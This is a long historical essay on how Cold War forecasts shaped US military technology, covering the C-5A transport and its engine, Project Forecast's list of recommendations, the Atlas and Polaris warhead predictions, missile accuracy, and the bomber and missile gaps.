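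The request for such an aircraft came before the forecast, though. *The Chronological History of the C-5 Galaxy* (2003), by Leland and Wilcoxson, historians at the Air Force's airlift command, records that the head of the command's predecessor asked for a new jet transport on 9 October 1961. He wanted it to carry 100,000 pounds for 4,500 nautical miles, including outsize cargo that would not fit in existing aircraft. According to an article on the aircraft at doc.surf, a formal requirement followed in July 1962, and four manufacturers proposed designs with six engines. The Army judged that specification inadequate, and by late 1963 the Air Force had replaced it with one for a four-engined aircraft. In October 1963 the airlift service needed 234 aircraft and 63 hours to move 15,500 troops and their equipment from Texas to Germany. Its commander later estimated that 42 C-5As could have done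 the job in 13 hours.

Forecast therefore did not originate the heavy transport, and the Air Force would probably have bought one without it. Only the new date, and perhaps the size of the first order, can be traced to the forecasters.

McNamara announced in December 1964 that the Pentagon would build the aircraft, and in September 1965 that Lockheed had won the contract. The first C-5A flew on 30 June 1968. The airlift command received its first C-5A in December 1969, for training crews, and its first operational one on 6 June 1970, which lost a wheel as it landed. In September 1971 an engine broke off another C-5A as it taxied for take-off. Inspectors then found cracks in the engine mountings of a third, and the command grounded the fleet until it had checked every aircraft.

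The C-5A also ran over budget. The Air Force bought it under a new method, Total Package Procurement, in which manufacturers bid for development and production together, before anyone had flown a prototype. EBSCO's account gives an original estimate of $1.9 billion for 115 aircraft and a projected overrun of $2.1 billion. The overrun led Senator William Proxmire to hold hearings in 1969. Under the contract's repricing formula, higher costs on the first batch of aircraft raised the price of the second. The Air Force stopped buying after 81 aircraft.

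The most serious fault was in the wings. Lockheed had removed metal from them to meet the weight specified in its contract. In July 1969 a test wing broke at about 128% of the heaviest load expected in service, when it should have held to 150%. The Air Force limited the aircraft's peacetime loads, and in the 1980s it replaced the fleet's wings for about $1.5 billion.

Air & Space Forces Magazine, in its profile of the aircraft, blames these problems on an overambitious performance requirement and the contracting method rather than the early date. A slower schedule might have allowed Lockheed to find the weak wing before it had built many aircraft, but the company would still have faced the same weight limit and contract.

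The new date did bring the aircraft forward. The first operational C-5A arrived about sixteen months after the forecast date but about a year and a half before the original one. If the aircraft would otherwise have arrived on the original date, k from the earlier illustration is about one half. But large programmes usually slip, so it would probably have arrived later than that, which makes k higher. However, the aircraft that arrived in 1970 could not carry its full design load for its intended life. If "ready for use" means meeting the requirement, the C-5A became ready in the 1980s, and the forecast was well over a decade too early.

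The C-5A was also closer to the airlift command's request than to the forecast. It could carry 100,000 pounds for 5,500 nautical miles, 1,000 miles farther than the command had asked for in 1961. The panels had imagined cargo aircraft with a gross weight of up to two million pounds, made partly of new composite materials. The C-5A weighed about 700,000 pounds, and its structure was mostly aluminium. By 1966 Schriever was complaining that it badly compromised the original idea.

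### An engine with a longer history

Alexander Flax, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development from 1963 to 1969, later credited Project Forecast with the C-5A's high-bypass engine. In a turbofan, a large fan at the front drives some of the air around the engine's hot core. The bypass ratio is the amount of air that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it. A higher ratio saves fuel at the speeds transport aircraft fly, but the core has to run hotter to turn the bigger fan.

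The record of who worked on the engine doesn't support his account. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Jet Age in Review* (1997) traces the idea to Cliff Simpson, an engineer at the Air Force's propulsion laboratory in Ohio in the early 1950s. Most specialists then thought the bypass flow had to stay modest, and early studies suggested a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. Simpson pushed for paper studies of much higher ratios and eventually ran a successful small-scale test at 12 to 1. From the late 1950s, the laboratory also paid for lighter, more powerful engine cores.

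Manufacturers were also developing the technology. GE Aerospace's history of the engine dates General Electric's GE1, the experimental core from which the C-5A's engine descended, to 1962. The company had lost money on its first airliner engine and wanted a core it could adapt to many uses. GE Aerospace's *50 years ago* (2018) adds that General Electric ran an existing military engine with a large front fan in 1963, and that its engine chief, Gerhard Neumann, then showed an Air Force general a drawing of a high-bypass engine with twice the thrust of current ones. These are a company's own accounts of its success, but the magazine's history also describes the technology as well advanced by the early 1960s.

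The forecasters were close to this work. The lists of proposed panel members in the Ford Library's folder include a C. Simpson from the Air Force's aircraft division, almost certainly the same man, on the propulsion panel. He would have served with Hans von Ohain, co-inventor of the jet engine, and staff from United Aircraft, which owned the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. When these people predicted efficient turbofans, they were largely reporting on their own laboratories. That is a sound basis for a prediction, but it means the engine easily passes the first of the four tests, because the work was already under way.

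The Air Force chose General Electric's TF39 design in 1965. The engine had a bypass ratio of 8 to 1 and was about 25% more efficient than the turbofans then in service. Schriever's early date was a less reckless forecast than it looks. Nobody had built the TF39 when he set the date, but engineers had already tested its main principles, and the airframe caused more trouble than the engine.

Pratt & Whitney lost the C-5A competition and then built the JT9D, the first high-bypass engine on an airliner, for the Boeing 747. Rolls-Royce built another for the Lockheed L-1011. The companies developed these high-bypass engines within a few years of each other, but hardly independently, since the C-5A competition had already pushed Pratt & Whitney to design a big engine, and Boeing and Lockheed to design big aircraft. Air Force money probably made the jumbo jet arrive sooner, but the 1961 request and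 Simpson's persistence deserve more of the credit for that than the 1963 panels.

The Soviet Union offers a rougher comparison. Its An-22, which first flew in 1965, could carry tanks but used propellers. The An-124, a jet in the C-5's class, did not fly until 1982. So a country could build a heavy transport without the American forecast, but the Soviet Union went a long time without a jet like the C-5.

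### What became of the list

The table shows what became of nine of the recommendations. Most of the pre-1967 funding details come from Gorn, and the percentages are shares of the amount Schriever's command requested.

| Forecast | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CX-X heavy transport | Three squadrons approved in 1964; contract for 58 aircraft in 1965 | C-5A, first operational aircraft in 1970, new wings in the 1980s |
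| High-bypass turbofan | About $500 million to General Electric from 1965 | TF39, in service with the C-5A; a model for airliner engines |
| Boron composites, ten times stronger than steel | 17% of the request | Boron tails on two fighters; graphite fibres replaced boron |
| Hitting Missile, accurate to 10 feet | Development office opened in April 1964 | No missile of that name; guided bombs in Vietnam from the late 1960s |
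| Precision-strike bomber | Mostly studies until 1970 | B-1, cancelled in 1977, revived in 1981, in service in 1986 |
| Vertical take-off light transport | A more cautious design, the C-142B, in place of the one proposed | Prototypes of the C-142 flew from 1964; no production |
| Manned Orbiting Laboratory | More than $1 billion | Cancelled in 1969 before any crew flew |
| Intercontinental missiles accurate to 0.1 nautical miles | New guidance programme refused in 1964 | Reached by the 1980s |
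| Hypersonic aircraft, Mach 6 | Less than 20% of the request for its engine | None in service |

Project Forecast's panels were right that the Air Force needed lighter structures, but wrong to expect boron to be the best way to get them. Boron filaments are very strong and stiff for their weight, and the panels thought that plastics reinforced with them could cut a vehicle's empty weight by as much as three-quarters. *Retrospective Study of Selected DoD Materials and Structures Research and Development Programs* (Hove and Gowen, 1979) reports that an industrial researcher announced the filaments' properties in 1959 and that the Air Force's materials laboratory then paid for a large development effort. Boron went into the tails of the F-14 and F-15 fighters, but it cost about $200 a pound, and by the late 1970s manufacturers could buy graphite fibre for as little as $17 a pound. The weight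 savings were also much smaller than the panels had suggested. A set of composite parts for the B-1 bomber weighed about a quarter less than the metal versions.

Graphite also gives the best evidence on whether others developed the technology without the forecast. Union Carbide was selling graphite cloth by 1959. In about 1965 the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Britain developed a fibre from a different raw material, and by the late 1970s most fibre sold in the United States was of that kind, some of it from Japan. American aircraft would very probably have had composite parts without Project Forecast.

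The Hitting Missile was supposed to strike within ten feet of its target from ten miles away. The forecasters expected it to steer by matching optical images, and wanted versions with both small nuclear warheads and ordinary explosive. The Air Force got a simpler weapon, the laser-guided bomb, which it first used in Vietnam in 1968. These bombs fell towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft held on the target, and many landed within a few yards. Schriever's development office makes a direct link between the forecast and the bombs plausible. But the Navy was already testing a television-guided bomb, the Walleye, when the panels met, and the laser dated only from 1960, so several groups had reason to try laser guidance at about that time.

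The panels also joined an existing effort to improve missile accuracy. In April 1963, when the panels were just starting to meet, McNamara's department was asking Congress for $190 million for an improved, more accurate Minuteman missile.

### The cuts as a natural experiment

In the summer of 1965 the panel chairmen met Schriever and reported "good progress". But in July 1966 his staff wrote that the Air Force's research and development funds had fallen steadily since 1961, and in August a task force put that year's level at a ten-year low. The war in Vietnam was absorbing money, and McNamara's officials wanted tighter management and preferred equipment that needed little new research. Schriever, who retired that August, spoke of a "technologically stagnant force". These documents all came from the command that wanted the money, so it had a strong reason to present the cuts as a disaster.

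Even so, the cuts allow a better comparison than those of 1947, because the war took money from promising and unpromising ideas alike. In the table, though, funding and success are only loosely related. The orbiting laboratory received more than a billion dollars but never entered service, partly because uncrewed satellites could do the same job. Composites came into use even though they received about a sixth of the money the command had requested.

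Money seems to have had more effect on dates. The 1966 task force estimated that the cuts had delayed composites, missile guidance and the hypersonic engine from the 1970s to the 1980s. Accurate missiles and composites in quantity did arrive in about the 1980s. The hypersonic aircraft did not, although the Air Force put far more money into the idea that decade through its National Aerospace Plane, which ended in the 1990s without a flight. Nine cases are too few to prove much, and McNamara's officials may have protected the items they thought most likely to work.

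Whether work was already under way predicts the results a little better. The transport, the engine and guided weapons all had teams, test results or a customer before LeMay signed his letter. But engineers had also been working on vertical take-off for years, and the panels expected lift engines with eight times the thrust-to-weight ratio of existing ones. The C-142 flew well enough, but no service wanted it enough to buy it.

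Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Shortcuts to the Future* (1987) explains that the panels did not recommend heavy investment in computing because they expected the electronics industry to meet military needs. The industry did improve computers enormously, but it designed its integrated circuits mostly for commercial customers, and the Pentagon later had to pay for faster chips for weapons. Computing, perhaps the most important technology of the following decades, therefore grew largely outside the forecast.

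### The witnesses

Most of the favourable assessments of Project Forecast come from people who ran it, paid for it or took part. Flax, who was in charge of Air Force research during the project, spoke to Gorn about it in 1986, more than twenty years later. He credited it with the C-5A's engine, high-strength composites and the Hitting Missile, all of which had earlier origins or rivals elsewhere.

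Schriever's view of the study improved with time. When he complained in 1966, he was arguing for a larger budget. In 1973, looking back on his career, he called the study "a hell of an exercise", said that the Air Force had faithfully carried out its exploratory parts, and traced the "smart" bombs of Vietnam and the A-10 attack aircraft to it. Both the complaint and the praise could be sincere, but neither is independent evidence.

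Zuckert considered Forecast his greatest accomplishment as Secretary, though he estimated that he had spent no more than twenty hours on it. He valued it more for making the Air Force examine itself than for any single proposal.

Peter Murray, who helped draft the study and later ran an Air Force laboratory, recalled that scientists and engineers returned to their offices with new ideas and put small sums into local budgets to pursue them. They did this even while McNamara's office was cutting the larger programmes. By his account, this work produced results when funds rose again in the mid-1970s. If he was right, the forecast had an influence missing from the table, since nobody at headquarters would have recorded it.

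By the 1980s the Air Force had begun a successor study, Forecast II. An officer in charge of controlling that programme told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1987 that the first study had proved "extremely conservative" in almost every area. That is hard to reconcile with the orbiting laboratory, the vertical take-off transports or the Mach 6 aircraft. The claim was also useful to the Air Force, which was asking for money to carry out Forecast II.

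A rival study shows how much the sponsor mattered. In January 1964 LeMay asked the Scientific Advisory Board to report on tactical air warfare. The board's task force produced nine volumes, and the Air Staff asked 75 organisations to comment on them. The official reply praised the work but argued that the Air Force was already doing most of what the scientists recommended, including developing homing weapons much like those for which Schriever had opened an office in 1964. Gorn attributes the cool reception to the board's lack of a military sponsor to sell its case. Schriever could sell his own case and had a staff to put it into the budget.

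## Forecasts used as design targets: Atlas and Polaris

Schriever set the C-5A's date before anyone had built its engine. Atlas, the missile programme that made his name, rested on a riskier bet of the same kind. The Air Force began serious work on Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1954, and sized it for a hydrogen bomb that nobody had yet made.

Designers have to fix a missile's size years before it flies, and the size depends mainly on the warhead's weight. A missile designed for existing warheads will be larger than it needs to be. Designing for a lighter warhead that physicists expect to have ready in time makes the missile smaller and cheaper, but useless if the physicists are wrong. That choice also gives the government a strong reason to pay for the lighter warhead, because it is already paying for a rocket that cannot carry a heavier one, and it gives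 the weapons laboratory a weight limit and a delivery date.

### The bomb that shrank Atlas

In January 1951 the Air Force hired Convair, the company behind the cancelled MX-774, to study a long-range missile. According to Neufeld (1990), the Air Force's official history of its ballistic missiles, the missile had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles with a circular error probable of 1,500 feet, meaning that half of its shots were expected to land within that distance of the target. A fission bomb was heavy for its power, so the missile needed a huge rocket and still had to land close to its target. Schriever later estimated that a missile of this kind would have weighed a million pounds.

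By then physicists expected better bombs. According to a July 1952 RAND summary report, Los Alamos, the government's first nuclear weapons laboratory, was predicting bombs of 1 to 25 megatons within a few years. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. That November the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which released 10.4 megatons but weighed 82 tons because its fuel had to stay extremely cold. Designers were already working on lighter versions with solid fuel.

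The forecast that changed Atlas came four months later. *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) describes a March 1953 meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board at which Edward Teller and John von Neumann predicted a one-megaton bomb weighing less than a ton by 1960. Teller had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and von Neumann, a Princeton mathematician, had also worked on it. Schriever, then a colonel, was there to discuss a bomber. In May he went to Princeton to check the prediction with von Neumann, and he told Trevor Gardner, the Air Force secretary's assistant for research, who made the same trip twelve days later.

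Gardner was already publicly in favour of long-range missiles. In October 1953 he set up an eleven-member committee under von Neumann, code-named Tea Pot, to review the Air Force's programmes. He recalled choosing some members because he hoped they could win over sceptical officers. Two other members, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, owned a new company that provided the committee's technical support. The Air Force later hired the company to help manage the missile programme. Rival manufacturers resented its role, and Neufeld notes that the Air Force barred it from making missile parts without special permission. Gardner clearly wanted a favourable answer, and some of his advisers gained from one. The warhead estimate was better founded, because von Neumann knew the bomb work first-hand.

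Von Neumann's committee reported on 10 February 1954, two days after Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at RAND, published a similar study. The table compares their figures with those for the earlier plans and the first operational model, Atlas D.

| | Warhead weight | Circular error probable | Operational date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convair study, 1951 | 8,000 lb | 1,500 feet | None set |
| Air Force plan, 1953 | 3,000 lb | 1,500 feet | 1965 |
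| RAND, February 1954 | 1,500 lb | 3,000 feet | Before 1960 |
| Von Neumann committee, February 1954 | 1,500 lb | 2 to 3 nautical miles | 1960 to 1962 |
| Atlas D as built | About 1,650 lb | Under 1 nautical mile | Autumn 1959 |

The 1965 date comes from the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, which describes it as a compromise between Air Force headquarters and the research command, which wanted to move faster. The finished warhead's weight and its yield of 1.1 or 1.44 megatons come from *SM-65 Atlas Inter-Continental Ballistic Missile System*, a page on an enthusiasts' website. Both were close to the forecast, and the warhead was ready in 1958, about two years early.

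Halving the warhead's weight allowed Augenstein to cut the missile's size by 40%. Atlas flew at about 250,000 pounds with three engines, whereas Schriever's 1951 missile would have needed seven. The bomb alone does not as easily explain the looser accuracy requirement. The expected warhead was about fifty times as powerful as the fission warhead first planned for Atlas, but the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its power. That distance would therefore be about 3.7 times greater, which turns a limit of 1,500 feet into about 5,500 feet, or nine-tenths of a nautical mile. Von Neumann's committee allowed two or three times as much, so it must also have accepted a different kind of target or decided that the old limit was needlessly strict. Time's *Missiles Away*, a contemporary article, explained the change by noting that a megaton warhead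 could destroy a large city without a precise hit. If Gainor has Augenstein's figure right, two groups expecting the same bomb chose very different limits, so the physicists' forecast did not determine the requirement.

Reentry heating was another obstacle, and it was overcome without a forecast. Pointed warheads melted in tests that simulated reentry. In 1952 H. Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, found that a blunt nose pushes a shock wave ahead of it, which carries much of the heat away. Augenstein used this finding in his study. Hugh Dryden, who had been von Kármán's deputy in 1945, later credited Allen's discovery and the lightweight bomb together with making the missile feasible. Gainor thinks historians have neglected Allen.

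### How much time the forecast saved

Augenstein's date depended on the Air Force giving the missile more money and a higher priority. Gardner quickly proposed spending $1.5 billion over five years, and on 19 March 1954 the Air Force secretary ordered the service to carry out Gardner's plan. On 14 May General Thomas White, the vice chief of staff, gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority. The Pentagon later cut the number of offices that reviewed missile decisions from 42 to ten.

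The cost estimate proved much less accurate than the warhead estimate. In September 1956 Schriever's office asked for $1.67 billion for fiscal year 1958 alone, although by then its programme included Titan, a second intercontinental missile. The Air Force secretary limited it to $1.34 billion. The administration ordered further savings in 1957, but reversed them after the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October.

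Atlas arrived more than five years earlier than the 1953 plan had scheduled. If, as in the earlier illustration, 1965 is the counterfactual date and RAND's date is the forecast, k is about 1, which would mean that funders made the forecast come true almost exactly. But 1965 is a poor estimate of when Atlas would have arrived without von Neumann and Augenstein. On 1 March 1954, three weeks after they reported, the United States tested a solid-fuel hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was nearly three times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Even without the committee, the Air Force would have learned from this test that light hydrogen bombs were coming.

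The test would not have settled the matter, since the bomb weighed more than ten tons and a 1,500-pound version was still a forecast. The committee's work also gave Gardner a plan that was ready when the result came in. The committee seems more likely to have saved a year or two than five, though how quickly the Air Force would have moved without it is a guess.

The political scientist Edmund Beard would probably have put it higher. In *Developing the ICBM* (1976), he argued that the real obstacle was the Air Staff's attachment to bombers, and that warhead weight was a "false issue" because fission bombs had been getting lighter since 1948. Gainor disagrees, pointing out that Beard relied on President Truman's memoirs and overlooked how much more powerful hydrogen bombs were, and that the design that made them practical dates only from 1951.

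The forecast matters more if Beard is right that officers resisted missiles because they preferred aircraft. Successful tests would have changed the minds of officers with technical doubts, but officers who simply preferred aircraft needed someone to push them, and a panel of famous scientists could do that. The generals who approved Gardner's plan also feared that the Army would take over long-range missiles if they refused.

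The commitment to the missile then led to funding for its warhead. Los Alamos developed the Atlas D warhead between mid-1956 and March 1958, when the missile was already in production for testing. Developing a warhead after committing to its missile became routine. Sandia Labs' *History of Mk38 Warhead*, a declassified account, describes a later warhead for Atlas and other missiles. The Pentagon limited its weight to 3,500 pounds, asked for the greatest yield within that limit, and wanted it in service in mid-1961. It approved the detailed military characteristics in January 1959.

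### Teller's promise to the Navy

In the summer of 1956 the Navy sponsored Project Nobska, a study of anti-submarine warfare held at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Its most important result concerned ballistic missiles. The Navy wanted to put them at sea and had joined the Army's programme to build one, Jupiter. Jupiter burned liquid fuel, which is dangerous in a submarine, so Navy engineers were designing a solid-fuel version. It would have weighed about 160,000 pounds, and a large submarine could have carried only four.

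At Woods Hole on 18 July, Teller said that a one-megaton warhead much lighter than existing ones was feasible within five years and that bombs would soon fit inside torpedoes, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. When asked whether this applied to the Navy's missile, he replied, "Why use a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon system?"

Teller had helped found Livermore as a second weapons laboratory four years earlier, and he was now promising something it had not yet shown it could do. Harold Brown, who led the work on the main stage of the bomb, was less confident, but he and his colleagues worked to deliver what Teller had promised. The Navy left Jupiter and created a new programme, Polaris, in December 1956. Its missile weighed less than 30,000 pounds, and each submarine carried sixteen. The Navy could not have gone back to a heavy warhead without redesigning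 the missile.

Teller's promise was less of a leap than it must have seemed at Woods Hole. A few days earlier, Livermore's director, Herbert York, had written to the Atomic Energy Commission that the laboratory was close to a small, light hydrogen bomb, according to the *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. York was optimistic because two designs had done well in recent tests in Nevada: a small, egg-shaped trigger that suited a narrow nose cone, and a new main stage that promised to double the yield for a given weight. Teller's promise therefore partly meets the first test, whether the work was already under way. But York's letter went to the agency that paid for warheads, while Teller's talk reached the people who were choosing a missile.

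Livermore also had its own reasons to promise a lot. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, traces their different strategies partly to military demand and to Livermore's position as the "second lab". It had to find work that Los Alamos was not doing. Los Alamos sent only token representation to the joint study that followed Nobska, and in August 1957 the government assigned the Polaris warhead to Livermore.

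The original plan was for a first operational missile in 1963 and full capability by 1965. After Sputnik, the secretary of defense asked for warheads by October 1960. The submarine *George Washington* went to sea with sixteen armed missiles on 15 November 1960. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls this five years ahead of schedule, counting from the planned date for full capability, but it was only about three years ahead of the planned date for the first operational missile. Sputnik, not Teller's forecast, accounts for the earlier date, although the Navy could hardly have met that date with a missile the size of Jupiter.

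Teller was more accurate about the weight than about the yield. The first Polaris warhead weighed a little over 700 pounds but produced about 0.6 megatons. A version with a yield of slightly more than a megaton followed in about 1962, roughly a year after his five years ended.

The early warheads were also unreliable. In the 1960s Livermore discovered that a faulty safety device would have prevented many of them from exploding. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in the autumn of 1958, when the design was still new. A government assessment from that year, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, warned that light hydrogen warheads, such as the one for Polaris, might need major improvements that only further tests could provide. After testing resumed, a submerged submarine fired a Polaris on 6 May 1962, and its warhead exploded 1,000 miles away as intended. As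 with the C-5A, whether Polaris was on time depends on the definition of ready, in this case whether it includes a missile with an unreliable warhead.

### A path that people expected to continue

The missiles that followed Atlas and Polaris became steadily more accurate. In the 1959 Atlas D tests, half the shots landed within a nautical mile of the target. By the mid-1980s, the figure for the Air Force's MX missile was about 100 metres. MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) argues that nothing about this progress was natural or inevitable.

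His alternative is a form of self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and their sponsors expected guidance to keep improving. Laboratories therefore proposed a better gyroscope, the spinning device that keeps track of a missile's direction, and the services paid for it because they expected it to work and feared that a rival would get one first. The new gyroscope then confirmed the expectation. Other lines of work that few people believed in got little money, so they produced little to change anyone's mind. In *Which dreams come true?*, Barnett, Starbuck and Pant (2003) likewise argue that Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip will keep doubling at a regular rate, holds partly because people expect it to.

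MacKenzie's case begins with doubts about whether inertial guidance could work at all. An inertial system steers by measuring its own acceleration, without outside signals. But an instrument in a closed box cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity, so the system has to track which way is down, and in the 1940s some physicists thought this made long-distance inertial navigation impossible. Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at MIT, persuaded the military to fund him anyway. His laboratory built a system that continually corrected its estimate of "down" as the vehicle moved around the curved Earth, and in 1953 it guided a bomber across the United States. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Guide for reading MacKenzie* summarises this change, which came from funded engineering work rather than new physics, as one from a "physical impossibility" to a "technical difficulty".

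Airliners used the same kind of technology as missiles, but airlines had different needs. Inertial navigation that drifted about one nautical mile per hour of flight was accurate enough to cross an ocean, and airlines then spent their money on reliability and lower running costs. Accuracy in civil systems levelled off while accuracy in missiles continued to improve. In terms of the four tests, this is close to an unfunded prediction, because accuracy largely stopped improving where nobody paid for more of it.

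The Navy and the Air Force also wanted different things from their missiles. In the 1960s the Navy's Polaris office saw its missiles as a way to destroy cities in retaliation, so keeping the submarines hidden mattered more than accuracy. This was a problem for the Air Force, whose missiles sat in fixed places and were easier to attack. Its planners stressed that Polaris was not accurate enough to destroy protected military targets such as missile silos. The Navy later gave up a star-sighting system that would have improved the aim of Polaris's successor, Poseidon, and it did not field a missile designed to destroy silos until Trident II, in 1990.

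Physics explains some of this difference. A missile in a silo starts from a point that surveyors have measured, while a missile from a moving submarine starts with any error in the submarine's estimate of its position, speed and heading. Accuracy would have been harder and more expensive for the Navy even if it had wanted it as much as the Air Force did. Trident II, which checked its course against the stars, later came close to the accuracy of land-based missiles, so launching from a submarine did not rule out high accuracy. But Trident II benefited from three decades of improvements in sensors and computers, so we can't infer from it how accurate a sea-based missile could have been in 1965.

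The history of the hydrogen bomb is a stronger reply to MacKenzie. Truman ordered its development in January 1950, and the government committed money and talent, but the designs available then would not have worked. The programme was stuck until Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of a different arrangement in 1951. Expectation and funding kept people looking, but they could not make the first idea work. Warhead weight and the error that winds and uneven gravity cause in a missile's path also have physical minimums that belief cannot change. MacKenzie does not deny that such limits exist, but his argument is better at explaining which possible improvements people made, and how fast, than at explaining what was possible.

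### The Soviet missile and the wrong forecast

Soviet engineers developed an intercontinental missile without advice from von Neumann or RAND, yet Gainor finds their path surprisingly similar to the American one. Stalin gave long-range missiles little attention compared with bombs and bombers, and from 1947 to 1949 nuclear weapons received nearly seven times as much money. Interest grew after a Soviet test of a low-powered thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. The government approved the R-7 missile on 20 May 1954, six days after General White gave Atlas its priority. Both missiles flew in 1957.

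This suggests that hydrogen bombs and long-range rockets would have come together in the mid-1950s whoever was on Gardner's committee. The American and Soviet programmes were not fully independent, because both had started from the German V-2 and Soviet spies had helped the Soviet bomb programme. But American intelligence knew almost nothing about the R-7, so the close timing was probably not an American reaction to it. The next steps were more closely tied to rivalry. Soviet missiles also became much more accurate in the 1970s, which might be because both countries were following the same physical path or because their governments were chasing each other.

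The Soviet designers did rely on a forecast, though, and it was wrong. In the autumn of 1953 the leadership asked the physicist Andrei Sakharov how much a future hydrogen bomb would weigh. He answered five or six tons, based on a design that later failed. Sergei Korolev, the chief missile designer, had been planning for a three-ton warhead and had to make his rocket much bigger, while the Americans were making theirs smaller. RussianSpaceWeb gives the R-7 a launch weight of about 280 tonnes, roughly two and a half times that of Atlas, and a maximum payload of 5.4 tonnes.

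The R-7 was a clumsy weapon, and the Soviet Union built only a handful of launch sites for it before retiring it in the late 1960s. But its power made it an excellent space launcher, and versions of it still fly. In October 1957 it put Sputnik into orbit, and the alarm in Washington brought the Polaris deadline forward by about three years.

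## Forecasts of a rival: the bomber gap and the missile gap

Von Kármán, Schriever and Teller forecast weapons that their own government could order. In the 1950s American intelligence agencies also forecast how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would build. American officials could not make these forecasts come true by funding the weapons, but an alarming forecast could lead the United States to build more weapons of its own, and the Soviet Union might then build more in response.

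The arithmetic from the engine example applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union would have built 100 missiles if left alone, and American analysts forecast 500. The forecast leads Washington to order 400 extra missiles, and Moscow builds one more for every two of those, so the Soviet force reaches 300. Here k is 0.5, which is the American response (one missile for each missile of exaggeration) multiplied by the Soviet response (half a missile for each extra American one). If either government does not react, k is zero and the forecast has no effect on the Soviet force.

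The bomber gap and missile gap forecasts of the 1950s were wrong about the Soviet force as well as the gap. If they had been wrong only about the gap, the people who made them could have said that their warnings had worked by persuading Congress to buy enough weapons to keep the United States ahead.

### Seven hundred bombers

In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959, which turned out to be about right, according to the CIA's official history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. But on 13 July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, the new Soviet jet bomber, and Air Force analysts assumed that the factory had built about twice that number. The CIA's historians think the same ten aircraft flew past more than once and there were probably no others. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes that nobody has confirmed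 this theory, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection on the missile gap.

The agencies pooled their views in National Intelligence Estimates, joint forecasts for the president and senior officials. One of these, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956), put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, which were long-range turboprop bombers, and predicted 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. Because the evidence was, in the estimate's words, "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary", the forecast relied partly on the analysts' own judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed.

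According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts started from the floor space of the Moscow factory that made the Bison, which they worked out from German wartime reconnaissance photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its output would grow as output at American aircraft factories had, and that the Soviet Union would build a second factory. They also believed that the Soviet leaders' main aim was to attack a long list of American military and industrial targets, which American studies suggested would take about 500 bombers. This was a normative forecast, because the analysts chose a goal for the Soviet leaders and worked back to the force it required.

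The table shows how the forecasts changed. The figures for the two later estimates include tankers and come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a comparison by the president's son, who worked in the White House.

| Year | Forecast made in 1956 | Forecast made in 1957 | Forecast made in 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | – | 150–250 | 100–125 |
| 1959 | 700 | 250–450 | 100–150 |
| 1960 | – | 400–600 | 100–200 |
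| 1961 | – | 400–600 | 150–250 |
| 1962 | – | 400–600 | 200–300 |

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in its bomber force, so it never had many more than 200 heavy bombers.

CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the error by studying tail numbers. The Air Force's figures depended on the factory building Bisons in batches of ten. The economists saw aircraft with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built in batches of five and that output was about half what the Air Force thought. Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small. They had a budget to protect, since a large Soviet bomber force justified a large American one, but their objection was reasonable on its face. Army intelligence, whose service competed with the Air Force for money, sided with the economists.

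### Faster B-52s, then slower ones

Alarm over Soviet air power changed B-52 production plans even before the July display. In the late spring of 1955, after conflicting reports on Soviet strength in the air, the Air Force secretary sped up the bomber's schedule by 35%. Time reported that the service would now have 500 B-52s by 1958 instead of 1959. The next year Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, raised the planned peak from 17 aircraft a month to 20. Stuart Symington, now a senator, held hearings on American air power, and the Senate voted the Air Force nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted. Wilson had called the campaign for extra money "phony", according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*, a newspaper report from that June in Papers Past.

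In the summer of 1956 the U-2, a new high-altitude spy plane, made five flights over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, the U-2's photographs disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons, and helped the White House refuse requests for more B-52s. Time's *Airplane Slowdown* reported that in 1957 Wilson cut planned peak B-52 production to 15 a month and said that intelligence had overrated Soviet production. But photographs could not show how many bombers the Soviet Union intended to build, and the 1957 estimate still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers for 1960.

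Boeing built 744 B-52s, the last in 1962, several years after the agencies had given up their forecast of a large Soviet bomber force. The forecast may have had a lasting effect on the size of the B-52 fleet, but Air Force generals had wanted a large fleet anyway. The change in the schedule is much easier to attribute to the forecast.

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

In late August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of the R-7, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik. According to a new estimate on 12 November, the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the end of 1962, or by the end of 1961 with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961.

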